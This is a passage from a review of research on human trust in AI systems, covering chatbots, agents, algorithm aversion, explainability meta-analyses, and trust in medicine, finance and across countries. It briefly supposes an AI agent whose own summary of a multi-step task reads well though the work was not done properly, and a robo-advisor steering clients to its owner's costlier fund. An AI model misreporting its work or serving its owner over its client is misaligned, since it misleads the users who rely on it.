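Reasonably strong evidence links worry to lower trust. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, perceived risk, including the risk of data misuse, correlated with trust at −0.34, and neither culture nor type of use changed this significantly. *Unravelling the dynamics of privacy, security, and trust in AI-powered self-service chatbots*, a review of chatbots in retail, reports that customers often prefer a human for complex or sensitive matters and that openness about how a company handles data can increase trust.

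Leschanowsky, Rech and colleagues note in *Evaluating privacy, security, and trust perceptions in conversational AI* that people have widely adopted voice and text assistants despite expressing concerns about them. This may be partly because people can feel close to a chatbot and still be suspicious of it. Sun and colleagues found only a weak relation between the two feelings. Some people may also be resigned to using AI. Bach and colleagues describe a study of voice assistants in which people who thought AI would become part of daily life anyway began to trust it because they saw no other option.

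Users have even less chance to check what happens to their data than to check a chatbot's answer. A clear privacy notice may reassure them just as much when the company doesn't follow it. If a chatbot says it will keep a secret, whether it does depends on the company's storage policy. Users could therefore trust a friendly chatbot to be discreet when the company hasn't earned that trust.

### When users can't check the answers

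If users can't check a chatbot's answers, its accuracy may have little effect on how much they trust it. The size of this effect depends on what they assume about the answers they don't check.

Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of answers wrong, and a user checks one answer in ten. If she assumes that all the unchecked answers are right, she will find errors in only 2% of all answers (0.10 × 0.20) and think the chatbot is 98% accurate. If it got only 10% wrong, her estimate would rise to just 99%. But if she judges by the checked answers alone, and checks enough of them, she will estimate an accuracy of about 80% for the first chatbot and 90% for the better one.

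*I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025), a study of chatbots for cybersecurity policy, cites Vereschak and colleagues, who concluded from interviews that people who can't evaluate an AI's response to a complex task have to rely on trust to make a decision. Accuracy may therefore influence trust least on such tasks, because users can't judge it.

The Edinburgh students trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and least for entertainment and generating citations. Bouyzourn and Birch conclude that trust depends on how easily users can verify the output. Coding fits this, because a student can run the code. But citations are also easy to check, and one student stopped trusting ChatGPT with complex questions after looking up its references and finding that they didn't exist. So being able to check the output can lower trust as well as raise it, because it brings trust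 closer to performance, which was good for code and bad for citations.

In the same survey, students trusted ChatGPT's citations less than almost anything else it did, yet confidence in its citations was the strongest correlate of overall trust. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as automation bias, the tendency to defer too much to a machine. A simpler explanation is that nearly everyone may trust ChatGPT to summarise, while only the most trusting students believe its citations. Confidence in its citations would then correlate more strongly with overall trust than confidence in its summaries would. Some of those students may well defer too much, but the correlation doesn't show that students in general do.

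A chatbot can also offer signs of accuracy, such as citations, that users don't check. *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots* (2025) cites a study of AI search in which citations and signals of uncertainty significantly shaped trust. These features help users calibrate their trust if they open the links, or if the chatbot expresses doubt mainly when it is likely to be wrong. Otherwise, citations make an answer look reliable without helping users judge whether it is.

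Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Gupta and Chauhan tested whether being able to check the answers changed the results, so their meta-analyses don't settle how much checking matters. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.58 between performance and trust in practical uses, but much of it probably reflects how well users thought the assistant performed. It therefore may not show that accuracy affects trust in fields such as medicine and finance, where answers are hard to check.

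### Chatbots that act

Some chatbots now act as agents that carry out tasks such as buying a ticket or editing files, but almost none of the pooled evidence is about them. Zhang and colleagues used "AI agent" as a search term, but they included only studies of assistants that can hold a conversation, and their search ended in July 2024.

The change from chatbots to agents resembles a move to a higher level of automation in a car. If a chatbot suggests a flight on the wrong day, the user can notice before paying. If an agent buys the ticket, the user has less control, the mistake costs her money, and she may not discover it until she reaches the airport. Questions about willingness to be vulnerable are therefore better suited to agents than to chatbots that only give answers.

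Performance should matter at least as much for agents as for chatbots, since people mostly use agents for practical tasks. Social presence may matter less while an agent works for an hour without conversing. It could still affect whether people hand over a task, because someone who has come to like a chatbot in conversation may be more willing to give it their card details.

Checking could become easier or harder with agents. A user can check the date on a ticket more easily than a claim about tax law. But many tasks involve dozens of steps, and the user may see only the agent's own summary of them, which can read well even if the agent didn't do the work properly.

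## What shapes trust in algorithms that advise or decide?

People have fewer cues for judging an algorithm with no body or persona than for judging a robot or chatbot. They can judge it by its results, the reasons given for them, and other people's opinions of it. Its accuracy should matter a great deal, but many users see few of its results and can react to a single error more strongly than the algorithm's record justifies.

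### Robotic, virtual and embedded AI

Glikson and Woolley's (2020) review, *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, compared algorithms with other forms of AI. It distinguishes robotic AI, which has a physical body, from virtual AI, which has a persona such as a chatbot's, and from embedded AI, which works inside other software. People may not know that embedded AI, such as a bank's credit check, is there.

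The 2020 review "Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence" found that trust in robots tends to start low and rise with experience, while trust in virtual and embedded AI tends to start high and fall. Perhaps people expect robots to be clumsy and software to be almost perfect, and experience corrects both expectations.

This pattern comes from comparing separate studies, though, so it could also arise if researchers mostly showed people robots that worked and algorithms that made mistakes. Because the review counted liking, attraction and general opinions of AI as trust, some of the rise for robots may be people growing fond of them.

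Trust in embedded AI doesn't always fall. Mertz and colleagues' *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* describes two studies in which many physicians were wary of medical AI at first and came to trust it by working with it. Those physicians started with low expectations, so whether trust rises or falls may depend less on the AI's form than on whether it turns out better or worse than people expected.

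### Stated and observed accuracy

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) examines how a model's stated accuracy and the accuracy people observe affect their trust in it. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. The stated accuracy affected their trust, but the size of this effect could change with the accuracy they observed.

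A handful of results is a poor guide to accuracy. If an algorithm is right 90% of the time, the chance that it gets ten decisions in a row right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Even if an algorithm's stated accuracy of 90% is correct, about 65% of users will see at least one error in their first ten decisions, so one error is no reason to doubt the figure. Three or more errors are a reason to doubt it, because the chance of that many in ten decisions is only 7% for an algorithm that is right 90% of the time, but 62% for one that is right 70% of the time.

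Users can sometimes see only one kind of error that an algorithm makes. A bank that uses a credit algorithm finds out when a borrower fails to repay, but it never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid.

### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the best-known reaction to errors. In one task, participants used information from MBA students' applications to forecast how well the students would do. They could earn money by betting on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. Before choosing, each participant saw how the model had performed, how the human had performed, both, or neither.

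People who had seen the model perform were less likely to bet on it, even when they had watched it beat the human. Participants lost confidence in the model faster than in the human when both made the same mistake.

One explanation is that people expect a human to learn from mistakes more than an algorithm would. Mertz and colleagues report two studies in which patients felt this way about doctors and AI, although a third found that people forgave an AI decision aid as readily as a human one. But an algorithm that never improves can still be the better choice. If it is wrong 10% of the time, it makes fewer mistakes than a person whose error rate falls from 30% to 20%.

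People are less averse to an algorithm when they have a little control over its output. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers let participants adjust the model's forecasts slightly. This led more of them to use the model and improved their forecasts. They seem to have valued being able to step in, like the people who want a way to take control of a self-driving car.

### Algorithm appreciation

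Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found the opposite preference and called it *Algorithm appreciation*. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their answer. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. They measured its influence as

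weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Participants gave advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. Weight is how far a person moves from their first guess toward the advice, as a share of the gap between the two. Someone who guesses 60 kg, is advised 70 kg and settles on 66 kg has moved 6 kg out of a possible 10, so the weight is 0.6.

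This preference weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly make forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate because of it.

The findings on algorithm aversion and appreciation can be reconciled, because people can favour an algorithm before they see it fail and turn against it afterwards. Glikson and Woolley describe this decline.

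### When each appears

The task matters too. Qin and colleagues' *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 442 effect sizes from 163 studies, with 82,078 participants, on whether people prefer AI or humans. They propose that people prefer AI only when they think both that it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task doesn't call for personal treatment.

When both conditions held, people preferred AI (d = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise, they preferred humans (d = −0.50, interval −0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan, where one of the researchers works, lists estimating the period of a painting and predicting a product's sales as tasks for which people tend to prefer AI. But for a skin-cancer diagnosis, patients may want a doctor to consider them as individuals, even if the AI is more accurate.

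The two conditions fit the results well, but they may not have caused the preferences. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each setting and how much the task called for personalisation, but settings that call for personalisation also differ in other ways. For example, diagnosing cancer has far higher stakes than estimating when a painting was made. An experiment could separate the effect of personalisation from that of stakes by describing the same diagnosis as either routine or dependent on the patient's history.

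A preference is also a comparison, so it says little about how much people trust either option. A patient may prefer the doctor to the algorithm while trusting both or neither. Qin and colleagues found stronger appreciation in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, and for robots than for algorithms without a body. The robot result is hard to reconcile with Glikson and Woolley's finding that robots start at a disadvantage, although the two reviews compared different things.

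### Kinds of explanation

Designers can also give users reasons for an algorithm's output. Suppose a bank's algorithm gives a loan applicant a score of 530, and the bank lends only to people who score at least 580. Researchers have tested explanations of several kinds, which in this case might look like this:

- **Feature importance:** missed payments lowered the score more than anything else.
- **Counterfactual:** with two fewer missed payments, the score would have been 590.
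- **Similar cases:** of ten past borrowers with similar records, four failed to repay.
- **General account:** the algorithm gives most weight to payment history.
- **Confidence:** the algorithm is 75% sure that the applicant would not repay.

The counterfactual is useful to an applicant who wants to apply again, while a loan officer deciding whether to overrule the algorithm may learn more from its confidence.

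*Trust in human–AI collaboration in finance* (Mirabile, Corazza and Alonso-Moral, 2026) lists two feature-importance tools, LIME and SHAP, among the methods of influential studies. LIME changes the inputs slightly, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. SHAP adds the inputs one at a time and averages each input's contribution over every possible order.

With two factors, the SHAP calculation is short. Suppose the average score is 600. The applicant's income alone would raise the score to 620, the missed payments alone would lower it to 540, and both together lower it to 530.

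| Order | Contribution of income | Contribution of missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | +20 | −90 |
| Missed payments first | −10 | −60 |
| Average | +5 | −75 |

The averages add up to −70, the gap between 600 and 530. Although the calculation is correct, the applicant would misunderstand the decision. They would conclude from this explanation that their income helped slightly, but their income lowered the score from 540 to 530 given the missed payments.

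### What pooled results show

Atf and Lewis's *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* combines 90 studies. The average correlation between explainability and trust was 0.196 (0.194 at one point in the text). Atf and Lewis call it moderate in the abstract and weak in the results. "Weak" is more accurate, because the figure is well below the usual benchmark for a medium correlation.

Squaring the correlation gives 0.038, so explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust. In an experiment with two equal groups, the same correlation corresponds to a difference of 0.40 standard deviations (d = 0.40). If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.2, an explanation would raise average trust by about half a point. Yu's average for transparency, a broader category, was only slightly higher at 0.26.

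The results differ a lot between studies. Atf and Lewis report an I² of 78%, which means that sampling error does not explain about 78% of the variation between results. By Hancock and colleagues' convention, that is far too much to treat the studies as measuring one effect. Some explanations may therefore raise trust far more than average, and others may not raise it at all.

More trust may not lead to better decisions. If people who receive a recommendation with an explanation do better than people working alone, the recommendation alone could be the reason. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) addresses this by showing the prediction and the explanation at separate stages of the same decision. It argues that researchers should judge AI support by how well people perform and recover from the AI's errors, as well as by their confidence and trust.

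Schemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, found that AI advice with explanations improved people's performance. But they found no benefit from adding explanations to AI advice.

### Why an explanation can raise trust in a wrong answer

An explanation normally supports whatever answer the algorithm gave. If the mole app wrongly rates a melanoma harmless, it can highlight the mole's smooth border, just as it would for a harmless mole. The patient sees a sensible reason and cannot tell that the app gave too little weight to the colour.

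The highlighted border might not be the reason for the rating. LIME, for instance, describes a simple model that imitates the algorithm near one case, and the imitation can be poor. Atf and Lewis warn that explanations can increase trust in false claims and don't always reflect how the system reached its output.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. How much harm this does depends on how often the AI is right. The table uses invented acceptance rates for a yes-or-no task, in which rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one.

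| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts right answers | 70% | 85% |
| User rejects wrong answers | 60% | 35% |
| User's score if the AI is right 80% of the time | 68% | 75% |
| User's score if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 60% |

The explanation raises users' acceptance in the same way in both cases, but this helps when the AI is right 80% of the time and does harm when it is right half the time. The break-even point is 62.5% accuracy. Researchers would therefore recommend the explanation if they tested it on easy cases and warn against it if they tested it on hard ones.

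An explanation is more useful if it exposes mistakes. A radiologist who sees that the software highlighted a label on the edge of an X-ray instead of the lung has a reason to reject its answer. *From Text to Trust* (2025), which tests commentary written by a language model as a substitute for explanations, cites recent research in favour of giving explanations selectively or in stages. It is hard to choose when to give them without knowing when the AI is likely to be wrong.

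### Medicine: clinicians

Mertz and colleagues searched three medical databases in March 2024 and included 40 studies. Fifteen of these defined trust, and no two used the same definition. The review counts studies and doesn't pool effects, so it can't show how much each factor matters.

Clinicians want more accuracy for life-or-death decisions than for care after an operation. In *The Challenges of AI Applications in Health Care*, an interview study, health professionals treated accuracy and reliability as preconditions for trust, and mistakes or confusing output sharply reduced their trust. But one study in Mertz and colleagues' review found that ear, nose and throat specialists valued efficiency more than accuracy.

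Many clinicians want to know which patients' data an algorithm's developers used and how they tested it, rather than how it works, so that they can judge whether it suits their own patients. That is sensible, because software trained on men in their sixties could be very accurate overall but unreliable for a woman of thirty.

The review's evidence on explanations is weaker than it first appears. It cites five studies to show that explainability increases physicians' trust, but its discussion section cites two of the five as finding that explainability made no difference. One of these is titled *Explainability does not improve biochemistry staff trust in artificial intelligence-based decision support*. With three studies in favour and two against, the evidence does not contradict Atf and Lewis's small average.

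Professional judgement is more likely to be an influence on trust that is particular to medicine. Eight studies found that physicians are more likely to trust a system that others in their field have validated. Five found that physicians trust a system more when it agrees with their own clinical judgement. In one of these, five of seven doctors said they trusted a tool for treating depression, and one explained that its advice matched doctors' opinions.

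Agreement with one's own judgment is an understandable but limited test of an algorithm. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each get 90 out of 100 yes-or-no diagnoses right, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 82 cases, of which 81 are right. Of the 18 on which they disagree, the algorithm will be right on nine. It could correct the doctor only in those nine cases, and a doctor who takes disagreement as a sign that the algorithm is wrong will miss them all.

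Alonso, Astobiza and Ortega Lozano (2025), in *AI-mediated healthcare and trust*, argue that AI, unlike a stethoscope, can challenge a doctor's authority as the person who knows, which might make disagreement with it uncomfortable. They list seven factors that could affect trust in healthcare AI: the professional's own dispositions, the AI's function, its presentation, the context, and the type of outcome, illness and treatment.

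Their list is a framework for future studies and doesn't show how strongly any factor affects trust. It is most useful as a warning against asking about trust in "medical AI" in general, since a doctor might trust software to spot a fracture but not to choose a cancer treatment. Alonso and colleagues also leave transparency out of their account of trust, because trusting means accepting some uncertainty. That is reasonable for a definition, but transparency can still cause trust, and the clinicians who ask about training data seem to treat it as a cause.

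### Medicine: patients

Most patients can't check an algorithm's diagnosis themselves, so they judge it largely by the people who endorse or control it. Mertz and colleagues describe a cascade in which patients trust AI that their doctors trust, and doctors trust AI that their peers or other experts have validated. Three studies found that patients were more likely to trust an AI endorsed by their clinical team, and three found more trust when a physician controlled the AI.

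Other research also found that trust in AI depends on doctors. In *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics*, patients' trust in the AI rested on good experiences with health professionals and on those professionals' expertise and accountability. One man cited his satisfactory hernia, knee and shoulder operations. In *Determinants of Trust in Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Health-Related Decision-Making*, a survey of adults in Saudi Arabia, a better relationship with one's doctor and greater satisfaction with care were associated with more trust in health AI. This may be because some people are more trusting in general.

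Banczyk and Dibbern call this kind of trust transitive. It works well if each person in the chain has checked something. But a doctor's skill in a knee operation is not evidence about the software, and if the patient relies on the doctor, the doctor on the hospital and the hospital on the manufacturer's figures, four parties may trust the algorithm because of one test.

Patients also raise concerns that matter less to clinicians, especially privacy, which can worry them even when they consider an algorithm perfectly accurate. In one Swedish study of breast-cancer screening, women were willing to share their data for research or to save lives but reluctant to share it with private companies.

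### Finance

Mirabile and colleagues searched one database in June 2025 and included 114 publications. They grouped the publications into six clusters by shared references, then read the five most central papers in each cluster in full. The clusters cover AI governance, explainable AI, human-like agents, interface design, robo-advisors (software that recommends or manages investments) and technologies such as blockchain.

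As Mirabile and colleagues acknowledge, this method can't show what causes trust or which approach works best. The blockchain cluster also fits poorly, because its most distinctive terms include "supply chain" and "agrifood traceability", and "AI" is only tenth.

The review shows that people in finance might trust an algorithm to be more than accurate and fair. Its definition of trust also includes auditability, compliance with regulations and "fiduciary alignment". A fiduciary duty is a legal duty to put a client's interests first.

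A robo-advisor can forecast accurately and still give advice that serves its owner over its client. Suppose it correctly predicts that two funds will each earn 5% a year before fees. One charges 0.2% a year, and the other, which belongs to the software's owner, charges 1%. After 20 years, €10,000 would grow to about €25,500 in the first fund and €21,900 in the second. If the software recommends the second, the client ends up with about €3,600 less and wouldn't notice by checking only the forecasts.

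This makes finance a good case for Mayer and colleagues' distinction between ability and benevolence. It also explains why the papers on explainable AI in the review discuss regulators so much, since a regulator might be able to audit a robo-advisor's incentives when clients can't. An audit trail that lets an inspector reconstruct thousands of recommendations could protect clients better than an explanation on each client's screen, even if few clients ever hear about the audit trail.

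The robo-advisor papers are mainly about how design affects acceptance. They discuss human-like cues, clear communication and users' self-confidence as sources of trust, and "overreliance" is one of the cluster's distinctive terms. Friendly design is a particular concern with robo-advisors because it can increase trust without making the advice serve clients' interests any better.

The review is less informative about borrowers. Its search required a term such as "human–AI" or "human-machine" and targeted studies of people and AI working together towards shared goals. Someone whose loan application an algorithm rejects isn't collaborating with it, so the review could easily have missed studies of such people.

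### Who answers for a mistake

Liability matters in both medicine and finance. Alonso and colleagues cite a finding that people are less willing to let AI make decisions when they think nobody can hold it accountable. In medicine, a clinician usually makes the final decision and can answer for it, which may be why patients prefer AI under a physician's control. In finance, a client may deal only with software, so the firm and its regulator have to provide accountability.

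Liability can also change reliance without changing trust. A doctor who thinks an algorithm is wrong may still follow it if she expects more trouble for overruling it than for following it. Another doctor may ignore an algorithm she trusts because she alone would be liable if it were wrong.

Accountability may matter more than trust to people who are subject to an algorithm's decision. A lender's algorithm serves the lender, which normally owes an applicant no fiduciary duty. The Austrian customer who was refused a phone contract had no reason to trust the credit assessment and could not choose whether to rely on it. An explanation was valuable because it could help that customer find and challenge an error. A study that asked only whether the explanation raised trust would have overlooked this purpose.

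## Why do antecedents differ between contexts?

Human-like features have an average correlation of 0.28 with trust in chatbots, but only about 0.02 with trust in automated vehicles. Performance matters for every kind of system, but according to Everett and colleagues, Kaplan and colleagues found that it predicts trust more strongly for algorithms and automated vehicles than for social robots and chatbots. These differences may arise because users can observe more about some systems than others and have different things to lose. Users may also treat some systems as tools and others as agents, or want different things from them. The sector and the country may matter too. It is also possible that the differences come more from how the studies vary than from how the systems do.

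People can trust one system more than another even when the same antecedents matter equally for both. Suppose patients rate their trust in a diagnostic tool at 5 out of 7, and citizens rate their trust in a surveillance tool at 3. If a more accurate version of each tool would raise both ratings by half a point, accuracy matters equally in the two cases. Much of the evidence on context is about how far people trust or accept a system, so it is only indirect evidence about which antecedents matter.

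### What users can observe

A system's accuracy can affect trust only if users notice it. *A Review of Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lockey, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) describes a street game in which teams received entirely accurate automated advice. The teams knew that following the advice was vital to their progress, but they regularly mistrusted and often ignored it.

Differences in what users can observe could make accuracy look more important in one domain than in another. Yu's average correlation between perceived ability and trust was 0.70. Suppose it is 0.70 for every system, and that accuracy affects trust only by changing how able people think the system is. To use invented values, accuracy might have a correlation of 0.60 with perceived ability in cars, where passengers feel every jolt, and 0.43 in chatbots, where a wrong answer can look like a right one. The correlations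 between accuracy and trust would then be

cars: 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.42

chatbots: 0.43 × 0.70 = 0.30

Passengers would seem to care more about accuracy than chatbot users do, although both groups respond equally to the ability they perceive.

This explanation fits Kaplan and colleagues' results for cars and chatbots, but it fits their results for algorithms less well. Someone whose credit application fails usually can't tell whether the algorithm made a mistake, so accuracy should be weakly related to trust there too. A possible reason for the mismatch is that experimenters often tell participants how accurate an algorithm is, or show them its errors. Participants also have little else to judge an algorithm by when it has no face or voice. If so, accuracy affects trust in algorithms more in the laboratory than it does among a bank's customers.

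Trust can also depend on when users see an error. Lockey and colleagues cite research in which early failures damaged trust more than later ones. They also describe an experiment in which people initially expected less of a human-like agent than of a machine-like one, but lost less trust in it when its performance got worse. This benefit of human-likeness would not have appeared if the experiment had ended before the first error, so the length of a study can affect which antecedents seem important.

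Researchers could test the explanation by giving some users of a system feedback after every answer and giving others none. If observation explains the difference between contexts, accuracy should be more strongly related to trust among the users who get feedback.

### What users stand to lose

Lockey and colleagues reviewed 102 articles and identified five features of AI that make trust difficult. They listed what each feature puts at risk for experts who work with AI, for end users and for society. The table gives some of their examples.

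| Feature of AI | Experts | End users | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to explain | Having to justify output they don't understand | Being unable to give meaningful consent | Power in the hands of a few firms |
| Inaccurate | Legal and reputational risk | Harmful or discriminatory decisions | Entrenched inequality |
| Automated | Losing skills and professional identity | Losing human contact | Unemployment and cascading failures |
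| Human-like | Relying on it too much | Sharing too much | Weaker human connection |
| Needs a lot of data | Answering for its misuse | Losing privacy | Mass surveillance |

They argue that people look for cues about their own risks. A radiologist who must defend a diagnosis may want to know how the developers tested the software, while her patient may worry more about who will see the scan. The antecedents of trust could therefore differ between two people using the same system. They could also differ between domains if researchers mostly study experts in one domain and end users in the other.

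The general principle comes from research on trust in organisations. There is little direct evidence for it in AI, because most studies cover only one group. Of the 58 empirical papers in the review, 47 were experiments, and these usually put participants in the role of a user or gave them no role. The table is therefore better read as a list of hypotheses than as an explanation of existing results.

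A few studies do support it. In one that Lockey and colleagues describe, students used an AI tool that graded their work. Explaining the grading procedure protected trust among students whose grade went against their expectations, but adding details of how the tool had calculated the raw grade did not. The explanation mattered less to students who got the grade they expected. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) describes a Swiss study in which certification labels raised trust in AI, especially when the stakes were high.

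However, high-stakes tasks often differ from low-stakes ones in other ways. A medical diagnosis is riskier than a film recommendation, but it is also harder for the user to check. A label might help more with the diagnosis because a mistake would be worse, or because the patient has no other evidence. An experiment could separate these explanations by using one task, such as estimating house prices, and varying both how much money participants could lose and whether they saw the right answers.

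Lockey and colleagues also expect people to behave differently on the road than in a safe simulator. If danger changes which cues matter, even sound simulator studies could give the wrong ranking of antecedents for real cars.

### Tools and agents

People might judge a tool mainly by how well it works, and an agent also by its intentions and how much control it takes away from them. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) is a meta-analysis organised around this distinction. It covers 287 effect sizes from 136 studies, with more than 119,000 participants. Each effect size compares people's responses to an AI with their responses to a human in the same role.

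The outcome is acceptance, which includes favourable attitudes and the decision to use the AI, so it is not a measure of trust. On average, people slightly preferred the human (d = −0.15, 95% interval −0.22 to −0.08). Li and colleagues then estimated how much each feature of an AI changed this preference while holding the other features constant.

The views of AI as a tool and as an agent lead to opposite predictions about three features. People who see AI as a tool should prefer it to be free, useful for many tasks and able to work without their help. Those who see it as an agent may take a price as a sign of skill, prefer a specialist and like being involved.

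| Feature | Prediction for a tool | Prediction for an agent | Change in acceptance (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs money | Lower | Higher | 0.37 |
| General-purpose, not specialist | Higher | Lower | 0.28 |
| Involves the user more | Lower | Higher | 0.05 (not significant) |

The result for general-purpose AI fits the tool view, and the result for cost fits the agent view. But only eight effect sizes came from AI that cost money, and the result depends on a few of them. Together, the three results don't favour either view.

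Li and colleagues also didn't measure whether participants saw the AI as a tool or an agent, and they recommend that future studies do. Researchers could, for example, describe the same software to some people as a tool and to others as an assistant that makes its own judgements. If the distinction explains why antecedents differ, the description should change how much accuracy or friendliness affects trust.

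The clearest results don't depend on the distinction. Acceptance was higher when people thought the AI was more capable than a human (0.48), which both views predict. It was lower when the AI carried out decisions itself instead of giving advice (−0.34). Similarly, in experiments that Lockey and colleagues describe, people were reluctant to use medical care from an AI unless it supported a human provider. But more automation doesn't always reduce trust. In another study they describe, people trusted a robot more when its automation adapted to the situation than when the automation was fixed or absent.

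Human-like features lowered acceptance (−0.38), although Yu found that they correlated positively with trust. The comparison with a human may explain this difference, because a chatbot with a name and a face may seem friendlier than a plain one but still seem like a poor imitation of a person. The evidence is also limited, as only 18 of the 287 effect sizes involved human-like AI. Without adjusting for other features, the effect was −0.15 and not significant.

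Li and colleagues found some evidence that antecedents vary with context. Capability, human-like features and whether the AI advises or acts all had more influence on acceptance in consumer settings than in professional ones. They suggest this is because consumers' data are more personal. It could also be because professionals have less choice about which AI they use, or know more about it. Some features had so few studies that, once these are split into two groups, the differences could easily be due to chance.

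### What users want

Everett and colleagues argue that people's trust depends partly on their own goals, and that researchers have studied this less than most other influences. They point out that someone choosing a defence lawyer may prefer a less moral one. Users of AI likewise don't always want the most accurate or ethical system. People trust self-driving cars that protect passengers more than cars that protect pedestrians, presumably because they imagine themselves as the passenger.

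Everett and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to cheat at a dice task when they could delegate the decision to an opaque algorithm. They suggest that delegating distances people from the act and lets them deny responsibility. If so, explaining what the algorithm was going to do would make it less attractive to those users. Explainability could therefore increase reliance among people who want to make a good decision and reduce it among people who want an excuse.

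Self-interest can also influence how people judge fairness. Biały and colleagues describe an American study in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when its prediction favoured them, even if they had read that it was biased against a particular group. An algorithm's bias could therefore appear to affect trust much less in a survey of successful loan applicants than in a survey of rejected ones.

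These findings show that people's aims can affect their judgements, but not that aims explain the differences between robots, cars, chatbots and algorithms. Aims could explain those differences only if people wanted different things from each kind of system. This is plausible, since many people talk to chatbots for company and few take taxis for that reason. But the same chatbot can provide company and check a contract, so aims may vary as much within a kind of system as between kinds. Also, the dice experiment measured delegation, and a person can delegate cheating to an algorithm without trusting it with anything else.

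### Sector

Biały and colleagues reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI published from 2011 to 2025. Only about 10% of the studies focused specifically on trust, and nearly 60% used surveys. In the studies most useful for explaining why antecedents differ between contexts, the same people answered questions about different uses of a single technology.

In a 2024 American study of surveillance, almost 80% of respondents supported using licence-plate readers to track a vehicle suspected of involvement in a crime, but fewer than 30% supported using them to identify the owners of vehicles at voting locations. More than 80% supported risk-assessment software for emergencies such as hurricanes, but 36% supported it for judging whether someone might break immigration law. The type of technology and the respondents are the same in each comparison, so the purpose must explain much of the gap.

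But support is not the same as trust. Someone might oppose plate readers at voting locations because they expect them to work very well. Better accuracy could then increase support for using them to catch criminals and reduce support for using them to watch voters. A review that combined the two uses might find that accuracy hardly matters.

A preprint cited by Everett and colleagues gives better evidence that antecedents vary. It compared 20 AI systems and found that performance and morality were both positively related to trust. Performance was the stronger indicator for some systems, such as the AI in Google Maps, while morality was stronger for others, such as autonomous killer drones. Differences between research teams are unlikely to explain this, because the comparison comes from a single project. It doesn't show what causes the difference, though, because drones have higher stakes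 than maps and hardly any of the raters will ever use a drone.

The task may matter more than the sector. In a 2018 American experiment reviewed by Biały and colleagues, people judged algorithms and human managers to be about equally fair at mechanical tasks such as scheduling work, but judged algorithms to be less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, even though all these tasks belong to the same sector. Hospitals also use AI for both scheduling and diagnosis, so "healthcare AI" may be too broad a category to have one set of antecedents.

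Trust in institutions also helps explain why antecedents differ between sectors. In British interviews about AI used during childbirth, participants trusted universities and the National Health Service more than private companies to develop it. In a German survey, most people were more willing to give their data to public institutions than to private ones. People could therefore trust an accurate tool more in a public hospital than in a private app.

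### Country

The review of more than 500 studies counts how often researchers on each continent examined the 20 most common antecedents. Explainability makes up 7 of the 252 entries for Asian studies (about 3%) and 14 of the 92 for European studies (about 15%). The reviewers connect explainability with individualist cultures and social influence with collectivist ones.

These counts show what researchers chose to study, which may not be what users care about. They also suggest that research habits differ between regions. Ease of use, usefulness, effort and social influence, which are standard variables in technology acceptance surveys, make up 56 of the Asian entries (22%) but only 6 of the European ones (7%). A researcher who uses such a survey will ask whether the AI is easy to use and what the respondent's friends think of it. The results can't show that explainability matters unless the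 researcher adds a question about explanations.

The same review, by Everett and colleagues, compares average trust between countries on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages run from 47 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia. However, Norway also scores 80, based on two studies, while its neighbour Denmark scores 56, based on three. Culture is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The studies may have covered different systems.

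A better comparison would ask people in every country the same questions. Cvetkovic, Savolainen and colleagues (2026), in *User trust in AI and major tech companies in twelve countries*, did this with 11,259 people in late 2024, all of whom used smart technology or an AI application every day. Participants rated their trust in "AI in general" from 1 to 7 and answered questions about their attitudes to AI and their experience of technology.

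Two factors predicted trust in all twelve countries: a positive attitude to AI, and relatedness, meaning a feeling that technology connects people with others who matter to them. Three other factors predicted trust in only some countries:

- **Self-efficacy**, or confidence in learning to use AI, predicted trust in nine countries.
- **Autonomy**, the feeling that technology doesn't push people into things they don't want to do, predicted higher trust in Ireland, Finland and Poland, and lower trust in South Africa.
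- **Competence**, or feeling able to use technology, predicted trust only in South Africa.

Some of this variation probably comes from differences in sample size. Self-efficacy had a standardised coefficient of 0.07 in Portugal, which means that trust was 0.07 standard deviations higher for each additional standard deviation of self-efficacy, with the other factors held constant. The coefficient in Ireland was 0.10. Only the Portuguese coefficient was statistically significant, even though it was smaller, because the analysis had 1,312 people in Portugal and 340 in Ireland. Cvetkovic and colleagues ran a separate model for each country, so their lists of significant results don't show which countries differ from each other.

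Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference in autonomy between Ireland (0.24) and South Africa (−0.09), even though these are the two most extreme of the twelve countries. The reported significance levels imply that the gap of 0.33 has a standard error of at most about 0.08, so it is at least four times its standard error.

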